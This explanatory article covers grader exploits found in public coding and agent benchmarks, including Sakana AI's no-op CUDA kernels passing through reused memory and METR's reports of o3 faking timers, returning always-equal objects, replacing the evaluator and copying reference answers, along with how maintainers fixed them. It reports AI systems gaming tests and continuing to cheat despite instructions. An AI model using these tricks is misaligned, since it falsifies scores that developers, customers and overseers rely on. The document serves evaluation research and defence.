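# Grader exploits that outsiders found in public coding and agent benchmarks, and how they were fixed

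## How coding benchmarks are graded and what counts as an outside discovery

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks that researchers use to measure how well AI systems write software. Many current benchmarks test agents, which are language models that run commands, edit files and react to the results over many steps. Checking every result by hand would take too long, so a program called the grader decides whether the agent completed each task. The totals go onto public leaderboards, where developers and customers compare models.

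A grader checks only a stand-in for what its designer wants. *Examples of cheating in CAISI's agent evaluations*, from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, the US standards institute, gives a simple case in which the evaluator wants the agent to fix a reported problem in some code, but the grader checks only whether the code passes its tests. Sometimes an agent can pass the tests without fixing the problem. A grader exploit is a way to get a high score without doing the task as intended. Since early 2025, people outside the companies that build the models, or outside the teams that run the benchmarks, have repeatedly found such exploits in well-known benchmarks.

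### From task image to leaderboard

SWE-bench, one of the most widely cited of these benchmarks, takes its tasks from 2,294 pull requests (proposed code changes) to twelve popular Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. According to the SWE-bench overview, each pull request dealt with a reported issue and also changed some tests. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that human annotators checked.

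In SWE-bench Verified, the agent gets the project's code from before the change and the text of the issue, according to *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025). It doesn't see the gold patch, which is the human-written change that originally solved the problem, or the two groups of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail because of the bug and should pass once it is fixed. Pass-to-pass tests already passed before the change and should still pass after it, so a fix that breaks something else doesn't count.

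The code comes in a task image, a package that holds a program and everything it needs to run. The software Docker can use an image to start a container, a small isolated system that should behave the same way on any machine. For SWE-bench, the image contains the project, the right version of Python and the other packages the project depends on.

The harness is the software that sets up the task, runs the agent on it and produces the score. The grader is one part of the harness. In a typical run, the harness starts a container and passes the issue text to the agent. The agent searches the code, may reproduce the bug, edits some files and stops. Its edits form a patch, which is a list of changed lines. According to SWE-bench's *Evaluation Harness Reference*, the harness then applies the patch to the codebase, runs the test suite, determines whether the patch resolves the issue, and writes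 the report. The headline score is the share of tasks that the agent resolved. The trajectory is the full record of what the agent did and printed during the run.

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, from Anthropic, distinguishes the evaluation harness, which is the sense used above, from the agent harness, or scaffold, which gives a model its tools and feeds the results back to it. Brand and Denain estimate that a good scaffold can raise a SWE-bench Verified score by up to 20%, so a leaderboard score reflects both the model and its scaffold.

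Terminal-Bench sets tasks such as compiling code or configuring a system. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), each task has an instruction, a container, a set of tests and a reference solution. The grader examines the state of the container after the agent has finished. In the set-up that *MetaPI* (2026) describes, the harness copies the tests into the container only at that point, so the agent cannot read them while it works.

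That precaution protects the text of the tests, but the tests still run in an environment where the agent has worked. SWE-bench has a related weakness. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) points out that its grader relies on test output from inside a container that the agent's patch can alter. The harness does restore the known test files before grading, and NIST found that agents that had edited those files gained nothing.

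### A sorting task and two ways to cheat at it

Suppose a task asks an agent to write a function that sorts ten million numbers as fast as possible. The grader loads the agent's file, starts a clock, calls the function, stops the clock and compares the output with a correctly sorted list stored on disk. If the two match, the score is the time a plain reference function takes divided by the time the agent's function takes. If the reference takes 8 seconds and an honest agent's function takes 2, the agent scores 4.

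Another agent leaves the sorting slow and replaces the clock. Python lets one piece of code replace a function that another piece uses, and here the grader and the submission run in the same process. When the agent's file loads, it replaces the clock with one that moves forward a thousandth of a second with each reading. The grader reads the clock twice, computes an elapsed time of 0.001 seconds and awards a score of 8,000. The agent could also pass the comparison by returning an object that counts as equal to anything. Both tricks are grader tampering, which means changing or deceiving the scoring code, its tests or its clock.

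A third agent searches the container and finds the stored answer. Its function loads that file before the clock starts and returns the contents when the grader calls it. The output is correct, the clock is accurate, and the scoring code is unchanged, but the function never sorts the list. This is an answer leak, which means the agent can reach a solution while it works on the task. The leaked solution might also be a human-written fast sorting function in a later version of the project or on a web page.

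The two exploits need different fixes. The maintainer can stop a submission from faking the clock by measuring time from a separate process that the submission cannot reach. To stop it from reading the answer in a leaked file, the maintainer has to remove the answer from the container or grade on new lists that no file contains. Fixing one exploit leaves the other open, and a single submission can use both, as OpenAI's model o3 did on a task set by the evaluation organisation METR.

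How easy an exploit is to notice depends on the kind of score. An 8,000-fold speedup looks absurd, but on a pass-or-fail benchmark a false pass looks like any other pass and can be detected only from the trajectory. Reading the submitted code doesn't help if the agent copied a human solution, because that code is good.

CAISI makes much the same distinction. Its *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, uses "solution contamination" for information that improperly reveals the answer and "grader gaming" for solutions that exploit a gap in the scoring. In one of its examples of gaming, OpenAI's o4-mini had to fix a bug that made a check in the program fail. It turned the check off, and the tests passed without any change to the grader. The equivalent in the sorting task would be a function that passes by recognising the one list in the test and fails on any other.

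Answer leaks are also easy to confuse with training-data contamination, in which a model was trained on the benchmark's tasks or answers. NIST distinguishes the two because a leak at test time can help even a model that finished training before the benchmark existed. Removing a file from a container can close a leak, but it does not undo contamination.

Some undeserved results are not exploits. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes an agent that wrote all seven required tests but put them in a new file, when the scoring rubric required an existing one. The paper treats this as a fault in the task's wording or its checks, not as reward hacking. Graders also reject good work. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, partly because the grader required "96.124991…" and marked "96.12" as wrong; after bug fixes and a less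 restrictive scaffold, it scored 95%.

### Reward hacking where nobody pays a reward

Researchers usually call this behaviour reward hacking, a long-standing term from reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a developer lets a model attempt tasks, gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the model finds an unintended way to get a high score, training makes it more likely to do the same thing again.

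An evaluation score doesn't change the model, as a reward in training does. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* still calls cheating on evaluations "reward hacking", and explains in a note that the term is common and that the cheating is evidence of something the model learned when there was a reward. Evaluation tasks resemble training tasks, so the habit carries over. METR infers this from behaviour, since outsiders don't see the training runs, but the inference is reasonable. Evaluation software uses the word too, and *MetaPI* calls Terminal-Bench's pass mark of 1 a "reward".

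NIST's definition of cheating in evaluations depends only on whether the solution violated the evaluator's intent, not on whether the model knew it was cheating, because the evaluator's intent alone determines whether the score measures what it should. In the background chapter of the same write-up, NIST adds that if one model uses a loophole and another follows the spirit of the instructions, the benchmark unfairly penalises the second.

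How much this distorts published scores varies widely. Hamin and Edelman report that when CAISI searched its old evaluation logs, successes from looking up newer code made up 0.1% of the SWE-bench Verified logs, and successes from gaming tests made up 0.2%. On an internal version of CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, successes from cheating made up 4.8%. These are lower bounds, from models no newer than GPT-5. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) describes a large jump in score at the authors' company, the AI developer Poolside. Over one weekend, the score of its model Laguna M.1, which was still in training, rose 20% on the benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, to about 64%, enough for first place on the leaderboard. The main cause was an answer leak. A low average rate across old logs is therefore weak evidence that any one model's score is sound, particularly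 if the model is still in training.

The Poolside case also shows why the harm extends beyond leaderboards. Developers train agents on tasks built like the benchmark ones. *Meta-Task* (2026), a method for producing such training tasks in bulk, packages each one as an instruction, a container, a reference solution and a set of tests, and the grader writes a 1 or a 0 into a file named "reward". If the tests can be exploited, training teaches the model to look for exploits. METR warns against punishing a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, since the model may learn to cheat where the monitor doesn't see it. It suggests that developers instead patch the exploit in the scoring function, which it calls more robust, though harder.

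### Finders, maintainers and developers

Every discovery involves a developer, who built the model; a maintainer, who controls the benchmark's code, task images or leaderboard; and a finder, who noticed the exploit. A finder counts as a third party if it is outside the developer, the maintainers, or both.

METR was outside OpenAI when it caught o3 cheating, but it maintained the tasks. Poolside developed the model in its case, but the company Scale AI maintained the benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. CAISI had neither role when it reviewed OpenAI models' runs on SWE-bench Verified. The definition excludes a case at Anthropic, which developed the model, maintained the tests and found the problem itself. Anthropic noticed Claude gaining an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading git history (the project's record of past changes) left over from earlier attempts.

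An organisation can be an outsider on one benchmark and the maintainer of another. NIST calls Scale AI a "third-party evaluator" for catching models that looked up benchmark answers online, but Scale AI maintains SWE-Bench Pro and has to respond to problems that others report there.

A finder's role also determines what they can do next. METR could repair its own tasks without permission. Poolside could clean its own copies of the SWE-Bench Pro images immediately, but it had to propose a fix to Scale AI to change the benchmark for everyone else. Outsiders therefore have to wait for the benchmark's owner to act, and that delay is worth measuring.

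### Six dates, and why a code fix is not the last of them

"Fixed" can mean several things, so the history of an exploit needs six dates.

1. First warning: someone points out in public that the exploit is possible, even if no agent has yet used it. Epoch AI, a research organisation, did this for later commits (saved changes) left in SWE-bench's images.
2. Public report: someone publishes evidence that the exploit works, or that an agent has used it.
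3. Acknowledgement: the maintainer confirms the problem in public.
4. Code fix: the repair enters the maintainer's own code. An outsider's proposal doesn't count until the maintainer accepts it.
5. Release of repaired task images: the maintainer publishes new packages without the fault.
6. Rescoring: the maintainer corrects or withdraws old results that the exploit may have inflated.

Some of these dates coincide, as the second and third do when a maintainer reports a fault in its own tasks, and some of the other events may never happen.

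The gap between the fourth and the fifth exists because an image is a snapshot. If the maintainer of the sorting task changes the build script on Monday so that it no longer copies the stored answer into the container, every image built before Monday still contains the answer. People have good reasons to keep old images. Building the full SWE-bench set takes a long time, and builds on different days may differ because they fetch outside packages. Epoch AI therefore published its own registry of 2,290 ready-made SWE-bench images, which let it run SWE-bench Verified in about an hour. A change to SWE-bench's build script doesn't affect those copies until Epoch rebuilds them.

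Repaired images don't reach everyone either. By default, Docker downloads an image only if the machine has no copy of it. A laboratory that ran the sorting task last month will therefore reuse the image with the leaked answer, unless someone deletes it or sets Docker to download a fresh copy every time. SWE-bench's harness has its own setting for what to keep after a run. By default it keeps the images' shared lower layers but not the task-specific top layer, while its fastest setting keeps everything. When Epoch's registry opened, every image in it was tagged "latest", so an old copy and a repaired one would have the same name.

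Adams and colleagues found the reverse mismatch in SWE-PolyBench, another benchmark of the same family. Its published images were clean, but the code for building them still had the fault, so anyone who built them from source got the leak.

Correcting old scores after an exploit is fixed can take more than regrading saved logs. The documentation of SWE-bench's *swebench 5.0.2* lists a command that regrades saved logs without starting a container, which helps if the grader misread them. If a patch falsified the test output, the saved log contains the false output, so the maintainer has to run the patch again in the repaired harness. Rerunning the patch doesn't detect an answer leak, because a copied gold patch is correct code and passes every valid test. In that case, the maintainer has to read the trajectories or run the agent again from the start.

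## Sakana AI's CUDA kernels: speedups produced by an evaluation bug

The first case involves a benchmark that, like the sorting task, is scored on speed. On 20 February 2025 the Japanese start-up Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system in which language models write and improve GPU kernels. A GPU kernel is a function that runs on a GPU, a chip with thousands of small processors that work in parallel. Many threads apply the kernel's instructions to different pieces of the data. CUDA is the chipmaker Nvidia's platform for writing kernels.

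Most AI researchers never write a kernel, because the Python library PyTorch includes kernels for common operations. A custom kernel can still run faster than PyTorch's, for instance by doing two operations in one pass, so that the chip doesn't have to write the intermediate result to memory and read it back.

### What Sakana claimed, and how its system searched

Sakana claimed that its kernels ran common operations 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch. Halfacree (2025), in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, listed some of the examples, with speedups from 1.24 times for a complete image-recognition network to 57 times for multiplication by a diagonal matrix.

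The accompanying paper, *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025), reported that the system matched or beat PyTorch on 186 of 250 tasks. The reported median speedup was much more modest, at 1.52 times on those 186 tasks and 1.34 times on all 250. The 10-to-100 figure therefore described a minority of extreme results, where faked speedups would also be most likely to appear.

The tasks came from KernelBench, a benchmark that Stanford researchers maintain. Each task provides reference PyTorch code, and a submitted kernel has to produce the same output in less time. A hundred tasks are single operations, another hundred are short sequences of operations, and the last fifty are whole neural networks.

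Sakana's system worked in four stages. It first rewrote a task's PyTorch code as a plain function that took all its parameters as inputs. In the second stage, a language model translated the function into a CUDA kernel. The system compared the kernel's output with the reference output and returned any errors to the model for another attempt. The third stage was an evolutionary search for speed. The system gave several models, including OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, up to five correct kernels ordered from slowest to fastest, and asked for four new ones at a time. The harness tested and timed these, and the ones that passed could serve as examples in later rounds. In the fourth stage, the system used its archive of successful kernels to help with other tasks.

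A search like this magnifies any fault in the correctness check. A kernel that passes without doing the computation will probably also be the fastest, so the system will show it to the models as the best example to build on.

### From announcement to apology in about a day

Sakana published an archive of 30,615 kernels with the paper, 17,481 of which its harness had marked as correct. That made it easy for outsiders to run them. Users on X tried and could not reproduce the speedups. One user tested a kernel that Sakana listed as 150 times faster than PyTorch and reported that it was really about 3 times slower. The kernel also passed the correctness check only if the PyTorch reference had run first. (A kernel that does nothing is fast, so the slowdown makes sense only if the test made the kernel do the work.)

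OpenAI researcher Lucas Beyer wrote that Sakana's code was wrong in a subtle way, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up*, a repost of a news report from that week. He also said that the wildly different results from Sakana's two benchmark runs should have made the company stop and think.

Sakana admitted the problem on Friday, 21 February. Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer* (2025), a Japanese wiki page that collects reactions to the episode, has the full statement under the next day's date, probably because of the time difference. Sakana thanked readers such as the X user @main_horse for testing the kernels. It said the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check "in a number of cases", and that the system could also exploit faults in the benchmark's tasks. Sakana had already changed its harness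 to remove "many" of these loopholes, but didn't say how. It apologised and promised to revise the paper and the results.

Sakana also amended the February paper. It credited @main_horse and wrote that the exploit affected "a small percentage of cases", but gave no count and kept the original date and headline numbers. Three days after the admission, Clark still presented the work in issue 401 of *Import AI*, a widely read AI newsletter, mainly as a way to make much faster kernels, and treated the exploit as a curiosity near the end of the item.

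People disagreed about how much blame Sakana deserved. In posts collected on Scrapbox, the AI researcher Shane Gu complained that the company had made a big announcement without even intuitive tests. Another user, @kyo_takano, replied that it was an honest mistake, detectable only in hindsight. The bug is easy to miss when reading the code, but a 150-fold speedup is a reason to look for a mistake, and there is a quick way to check whether such a speedup is possible.

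### How a kernel that computes nothing can pass

Suppose the task is to double every number in a vector, and the input is [1, 2, 3, 4]. The fault works as follows in a simplified version of the harness.

1. The harness runs the PyTorch reference. PyTorch reserves a block of GPU memory for four numbers and writes [2, 4, 6, 8] into it.
2. The harness saves a copy of the result elsewhere and releases the block. PyTorch marks the block as free but doesn't erase it, since erasing takes time and the next program to use the block will normally overwrite it.
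3. The candidate's code requests an uninitialised output vector of four numbers. PyTorch recycles the free block, which still contains [2, 4, 6, 8].
4. The candidate kernel runs and writes nothing.
5. The harness compares the output vector with the saved copy. They match, so the kernel passes, and the clock has measured only how long it takes to start and finish an empty kernel.

If the candidate runs first instead, it receives a block of memory with whatever was there before, say [0, 0, 0, 0], and again writes nothing. The reference then computes [2, 4, 6, 8], and the comparison fails. This is why the order of the runs mattered in the X user's test.

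Testing more inputs doesn't help if the reference always runs first. With the input [5, 0, 1, 7], the reference leaves its output, [10, 0, 2, 14], in memory, and the empty kernel passes again. Lange and colleagues wrote in February that they had checked their top kernels for accuracy over a range of inputs, but such a check can't catch this fault unless it also changes the order or clears the memory between runs.

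A kernel that computes only part of its output can also benefit. If it computes the first two numbers and skips the others, the leftover values fill the gap. An ordinary bug that omits part of the output will therefore pass and look like a speedup, and an evolutionary search will keep it. This means the exploit could spread even if the models didn't understand the harness, which differs from the later case in which OpenAI's o3 tampered with the scoring code on one of METR's kernel tasks.

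This was an unusual answer leak, in which Sakana's scoring code was unchanged but the harness left the answer where the submitted kernel could return it. The harness can easily prevent this by running the candidate first, keeping the reference's memory block reserved until the comparison is over, or filling free memory with invalid values before the candidate starts. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* later listed "no-op kernels with memory reuse" among the common exploits KernelBench's maintainers had seen.

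### The fastest time the hardware allows

A kernel has to read its input from memory and write its output back. The H100, the Nvidia GPU that Sakana used, can move at most about 3.35 trillion bytes per second to and from memory.

Take the doubling task again, but with a billion numbers of four bytes each. The kernel has to read 4 billion bytes and write 4 billion, so the shortest possible time is

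8 × 10⁹ bytes ÷ 3.35 × 10¹² bytes per second ≈ 0.0024 seconds, or 2.4 milliseconds.

If PyTorch needs 3 milliseconds, a correct kernel can be at most about 1.25 times faster. A speedup of 150 would mean moving 8 billion bytes in 0.02 milliseconds. That requires a bandwidth of 400 trillion bytes per second, about 120 times what the chip has, so the result can be recognized as wrong without reading the kernel.

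For operations that do a lot of arithmetic, the chip's computing speed sets a higher minimum runtime than its memory speed does. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab gives the example of multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices. Moving the data takes at least 0.029 milliseconds, but the roughly 137 billion arithmetic operations take at least 0.138 milliseconds at the H100's peak rate, so 0.138 milliseconds is the limit. Real kernels should be somewhat slower because the calculation assumes perfect use of the chip, and the lab suggests that even a kernel that only matches the limit deserves a closer look.

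The check has some weaknesses. Very small inputs can stay in the chip's fast cache, where the main-memory limit doesn't apply. A large speedup can also be physically possible because the reference was badly written. And a fake kernel that takes a believable amount of time will pass.

### The revised paper and robust-kbench

Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, gave Nikkei Asia an early estimate of the corrected results. He put the gains closer to "the 10% to 100% level", according to the headline at Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*. That means kernels 1.1 to 2 times as fast as PyTorch.

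Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) published the full revision in September 2025, about seven months after the apology. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* presents a new version of the system and a new benchmark. Sakana AI now shows the paper's abstract at the web address where it had announced the 10-to-100-fold speedups.

The new system, which used newer models, reached an average speedup of 3.13 times on KernelBench's first 200 tasks. The average fell to 1.49 times when Lange and colleagues excluded almost 90 tasks they considered faulty. Most of these had an inefficient PyTorch reference that any sensible kernel would beat. Some had outputs that hardly changed when the input did, or outputs so close to zero that rounding errors could hide a wrong answer.

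Two of the paper's examples show how different these faults can be. The first task is to multiply a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere except on its diagonal. The PyTorch reference does a full matrix multiplication, zeros included. The new kernel multiplies each row by one number and runs 51 times faster. Its answer is correct and the speedup is physically possible, but a programmer could get most of that speedup by writing better PyTorch. The February announcement had featured this task as one of its main examples.

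In the second example, the kernel is 124 times faster. One of the task's later steps is a softmax, which turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1. Here each list has only one number, so the share is 1 whatever the input. The kernel inserts 1.0 and applies the last two steps, tanh and scaling, to that constant. Its code still contains the loops for the earlier steps, but nothing uses their result, so the compiler can drop them. The output is correct for this badly designed task, but the speedup is not evidence that the system can write fast convolutions.

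On 14 February 2025, before Sakana's announcement, METR published a study of KernelBench for which it had removed about 40 faulty tasks. Sakana's February paper cites the study but uses all 250 tasks, to keep the comparison with KernelBench's own results simple. METR's filters would have prevented some of the other inflated speedups, but they would not have caught the memory reuse, because that fault was in the evaluation code.

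The 1.49 doesn't confirm the original 1.52, because the February number is a median over successful tasks only, while the September number is an average over a filtered set, with different models. Sakana had promised to discuss how reward hacking had affected its results, but the September paper's main text doesn't discuss the memory-reuse fault. Nobody outside the company can therefore tell how many of the 186 successes depended on the fault.

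The new benchmark, robust-kbench, tests each kernel with several input shapes and several sets of starting values, and measures running time in more than one way. Its tasks come from practical networks, including a small digit classifier, the image model ResNet-18 and the language model Llama. Unlike KernelBench, it also covers the backward pass, which computes the gradients needed for training. Lange and colleagues report speedups of up to 2.5 times on the forward pass and smaller ones on the backward pass.

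Even these gains don't always carry over to other input shapes. The system had optimised each kernel's speed for one shape. When the researchers tried others, the kernels for two of the simpler operations lost part of their advantage, while the kernel for a ResNet block kept it. The researchers also had language models review kernels before the hardware test. These reviewers classified 73% to 82% of kernels correctly, depending on the type of error, but each was tuned on only 30 kernels. They are therefore useful for saving GPU time but much too unreliable to replace the test.

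### What Stanford changed in KernelBench v0.1

The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab, which maintains KernelBench, released v0.1 in 2025. Its post is undated but dates METR's study to "earlier this year". Besides the hardware check, the lab made three kinds of change.

Sakana made many tasks bigger. Tri Dao, a researcher known for his fast kernels, had pointed out that dozens of the original tasks finished within microseconds on an H100. Launching such a short kernel can take longer than running it, so the speedup is a poor measure of the kernel's own speed. Sakana adjusted the tasks in the first two levels to take between 1 and 15 milliseconds. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, went from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds.

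It also repaired faulty tasks. METR had filtered out 43 tasks, but the lab replaced only those it saw no way to fix, and it kept some redundant operations because they occur in real models. It rearranged sequences of operations in which a softmax always produced 1, the fault behind Sakana's 124-fold speedup. It also changed the recurrent-network tasks so that no hidden state carries over from one call to the next.

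Finally, it added a function, off by default, that draws test inputs from several probability distributions instead of only the normal distribution. This should expose kernels that are accurate only on typical inputs. It doesn't stop kernels from reusing leftover memory, because the reference computes the correct output for any input and may leave it in memory.

The lab's list of common exploits also includes submissions that call an existing PyTorch operation instead of a new kernel, and submissions that do the work on one CUDA stream (a queue of GPU operations) while the harness times another. The maintainers write that when they patch one exploit, new and often less visible ones appear, and they recommend that people inspect any high-scoring kernel by hand.

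### Kernel exploits in 2026

Later work supports that advice. In *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*, Hari, Balaji and colleagues at Nvidia (2026) had agents based on GPT-5-mini, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 write kernels for 59 KernelBench tasks. They then reviewed every attempt in three ways. One program flagged kernels that ran more than 10% faster than the hardware limit, another flagged submissions made up entirely of library calls, and a language model compared the code with a description of the work the task required.

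The most affected set-up used GPT-5.2 with a compact language for specifying kernels. Its average speedup was 2.85 times with the review, compared with 5.34 times without it. Exploits accounted for most of the difference. Some kernels ignored the input and returned a constant or stored result, some skipped a required step, and others computed only part of the output and filled the rest with zeros. The reviewing model flagged constant or stored results more than 100 times in each GPT-5.2 set-up, but rarely with the weaker models. These flags are a language model's judgements, so the exact counts are uncertain.

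The hardware check would have been a good defence against a 150-fold claim, but it caught few of the exploits, because most fake kernels weren't fast enough to break the physical limit. A kernel that skips a single step and runs twice as fast, for example, can pass. Hari and colleagues also saw that once one attempt had used a shortcut, later attempts in the same run tended to copy it. One would expect the same from Sakana's search.

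The team repeated the GPT-5-mini runs with instructions not to use exploits or rely on library calls, with mixed results. In the set-up with the kernel language, submissions made up of library calls fell from 345 to 51, but exploits rose from 50 to 95. In the basic set-up, exploits fell from 9 to 1.

The same study gives the best outside estimate of how much of Sakana's original work is valid. For each of the 59 tasks, the team took the fastest supposedly correct kernel from Sakana's public archive and had the language model review its code. If the kernel failed the review, they tried the next fastest. They found an acceptable kernel for 52 tasks. The average speedup of these kernels was 1.13 times, close to the bottom of the range Ha had given. The team used Sakana's timings rather than rerunning the kernels, so even this number depends partly on Sakana's harness.

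*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a 2026 study that defines reward hacking more broadly, found that 73.8% of KernelBench optimisations improved the score on the tests available to the agent but not on held-out tests. That figure includes kernels that simply overfit the visible tests, so it isn't a rate of deliberate cheating or of broken graders. The problem became more common as the search went on, rising from 26.4% of cases after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. Having the agent criticise its own work, at random points or after a suspicious jump in score, lowered the KernelBench rate by 17 to 19 percentage points in some cases.

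## METR's reports of o3 tampering with scoring code

Sakana's evolutionary search could have spread the memory-reuse exploit without any model understanding the harness. Less than two months later, METR reported that a single model, OpenAI's o3, had written code to deceive the grader.

METR is a research nonprofit that assesses whether the most capable AI systems could pose catastrophic risks to society. It had 15 days to test early versions of o3 and the smaller o4-mini. METR published its results on 16 April 2025, the same day OpenAI (2025) issued the models' safety document, the *o3 and o4-mini System Card*. In it, OpenAI reported that METR had detected reward hacking by o3 in roughly 1% of all attempts. On one task, Optimize a Kernel, o3 had successfully tampered with the scoring function in 5 of 24 runs.

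METR followed this on 5 June 2025 with *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, a longer post with worked examples, rates for each set of tasks and an experiment with different prompts.

### RE-Bench and HCAST

METR takes most of its tasks from two suites. HCAST is a large collection of software tasks, each with an estimate of how long a skilled person would need. RE-Bench is a handful of research engineering tasks, such as making a GPU kernel or a training script run faster. METR combines the two with SWAA, a set of very short tasks, to calculate a model's time horizon, which is how long a task would take a person if the model has a 50% chance of completing it. METR first estimated o3's time horizon at about an hour and a half.

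Most of this material is private. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the statements and solutions are public for all 5 RE-Bench tasks in the current suite, but for only 28 of the 157 HCAST tasks and 1 of the 66 SWAA tasks. METR asks developers not to train on the public tasks.

Just five of the 228 tasks can change the headline time horizon a lot. When METR left out the public tasks, the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to just over 7, almost entirely because of RE-Bench. METR believed the RE-Bench scores were legitimate, but if they had come from exploits, they would have inflated the time horizon by the same amount.

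### Three ways to deceive a grader

The June post contains several examples of code that o3 wrote. Three of them are real versions of the tricks in the sorting example.

In the first case, o3 had to make a program run faster. The grader had already computed the correct answer to check submissions against, and o3's code found that answer and returned it. This is possible in Python because a function can inspect the functions that called it, including their variables. o3's code also defeated the timer, so the run combined an answer leak with grader tampering. OpenAI describes one way o3 tampered with the timer on the kernel task, which was to replace the timing functions with its own. These recorded a minimal runtime, which produced an implausibly high score.

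In the second, o3 returned an answer that counts as equal to anything. Python lets a programmer define what "equal" means for a new kind of object, so the grader accepts the answer even if it contains nothing.

In the third, o3 replaced the evaluator. If the grader loads the agent's code into its own process, that code can define a new function and put it in place of the real evaluator. The grader then calls the substitute, which reports success whatever the agent has done.

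The separate process that protects the clock would also stop a submission from faking the comparison or replacing the evaluator, if the grader accepts only plain data, such as a file of numbers. To protect the answer too, the grader has to compute it where the submission can't read it, or wait until the submission has finished.

These exploits are very unlikely to arise by accident, unlike the memory reuse in Sakana's kernels. A programmer trying to make a program faster would have no reason to search through the grader's variables or write an object that is equal to everything.

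### Why RE-Bench had 43 times the rate of HCAST

The 1% in the April report was an average over all tasks, and o3's rate of cheating varied widely between them. In its June post, METR reported that o3 cheated in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST and about 30% of its runs on RE-Bench. On one RE-Bench task, o3 cheated in every run.

METR's main explanation is that RE-Bench lets the agent see the scoring function, whereas HCAST tasks generally don't. An agent that can read the scoring code knows which functions the code calls, where the timer starts and how the comparison works, so it doesn't have to guess what to replace.

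This is plausible, but the comparison can't isolate the cause, because the suites differ in other ways. RE-Bench tasks are mostly about optimisation, so a better score is nearly always possible, and an agent that has run out of legitimate ideas still has a reason to continue. Visible scoring code also doesn't explain why o3 cheated on one RE-Bench task every time but on the kernel task in only about a fifth of the runs in April. Some exploits are easier than others, which may account for the difference.

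In the task with the 100% rate, the agent has to speed up a script that finetunes a language model (trains an existing model further on new data). The script must still produce nearly the same weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The grader measures the running time and compares the weights with a reference set. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a later replication by a participant in an AI safety course, points out the obvious shortcut of copying the reference weights and skipping the training. The copy passes the comparison perfectly and takes almost no time. This shortcut doesn't require changing any scoring code, so it is an answer leak by the definitions used here, and better protection for the timer would not stop it.

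### How METR found the cheating

METR began with scores that looked too good. Checking these scores exposes exploits such as a faked timer, but misses those that produce a merely good score or an ordinary pass.

METR therefore also used a language model to look for cheating, and had people review runs by hand. An automated monitor can check far more runs than a person, but it may misclassify an unusual solution. It also has access only to the agent's actions and visible output, because OpenAI hides most of o3's reasoning from outside users. Human reviewers can settle doubtful cases, but someone must first find those cases among more than a thousand runs.

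Evaluators can also search the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts or answers. This can reveal a plan to cheat that isn't obvious from the final code. But the search depends on the developer's cooperation, and it can't find an exploit that the model never mentions in its reasoning. OpenAI wrote in the system card that reliably detecting reward hacking would probably require analyzing the model's internal reasoning.

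Later work by METR gave some support to that view. According to METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025), when a model needed its chain of thought to use a clue, the text almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to notice. Monitoring was more reliable for complex reasoning than for simple reasoning, so an elaborate attack on a grader should be easier to catch this way than a decision to copy one file, although the copied file should be visible in the trajectory. That summer, an AI system that METR used to review GPT-5's reasoning found many cases of cheating.

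Each method can miss exploits, so the published rates for o3 are probably too low. For the same reason, a later model could have a higher rate partly because METR had become better at finding them.

### Asking o3 not to cheat

If o3 had misunderstood what METR wanted, clearer instructions should have stopped the tampering. To test this, METR added different sentences to the prompt of one task and ran each version 20 times. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces the resulting percentages, which correspond to the following counts.

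| Addition to the prompt | Runs with reward hacking, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 16 |
| Use only methods the task's designer probably intended | 19 |
| Do not cheat | 16 |
| Do not reward hack | 14 |
| The script will help Stanford researchers working on Alzheimer's disease, so take no shortcuts | 14 |

The instruction that describes most exactly what METR wanted had the highest count, but that doesn't mean it made things worse. With 20 runs per prompt, two prompts with the same true rate would produce a gap at least as large as that between 19 and 14 about one time in eleven. The chance is greater here because these are the highest and lowest of five results. The experiment can't rank the prompts, but none of them came close to stopping the behaviour.

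After o3 had cheated, METR also asked it whether its approach matched what the user had intended, and o3 answered that it did not. METR concluded that the model understood the user's wishes well enough and that the problem was its goals. Transcripts from OpenAI's training runs suggest the same. Rogero quotes several in which models call their plans a "hack" or a "fudge" in their reasoning before going ahead.

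o3's answers show that it can recognise a cheat when somebody asks about it directly, but they don't establish that it was making that judgement while it worked.

The course participant who repeated part of the experiment interpreted the behavior differently. For a one-week BlueDot course project in December 2025, the participant ran the finetuning task ten times with o3 and used a language model as the judge, which marked all ten runs as reward hacking. Adding a sentence saying that the agent couldn't just copy the reference model made no difference. Neither did completely rewriting the prompt to list copying among the forbidden methods, which is strong evidence against a simple misunderstanding.

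The participant then noticed that o3 sometimes wrote about a "scoreboard" or an "autograder environment", as if it were in a competition. A competition-style warning that any attempt at cheating would lead to disqualification reduced the number of hacked runs from ten to three. In the other seven, o3 tried real improvements to the script.

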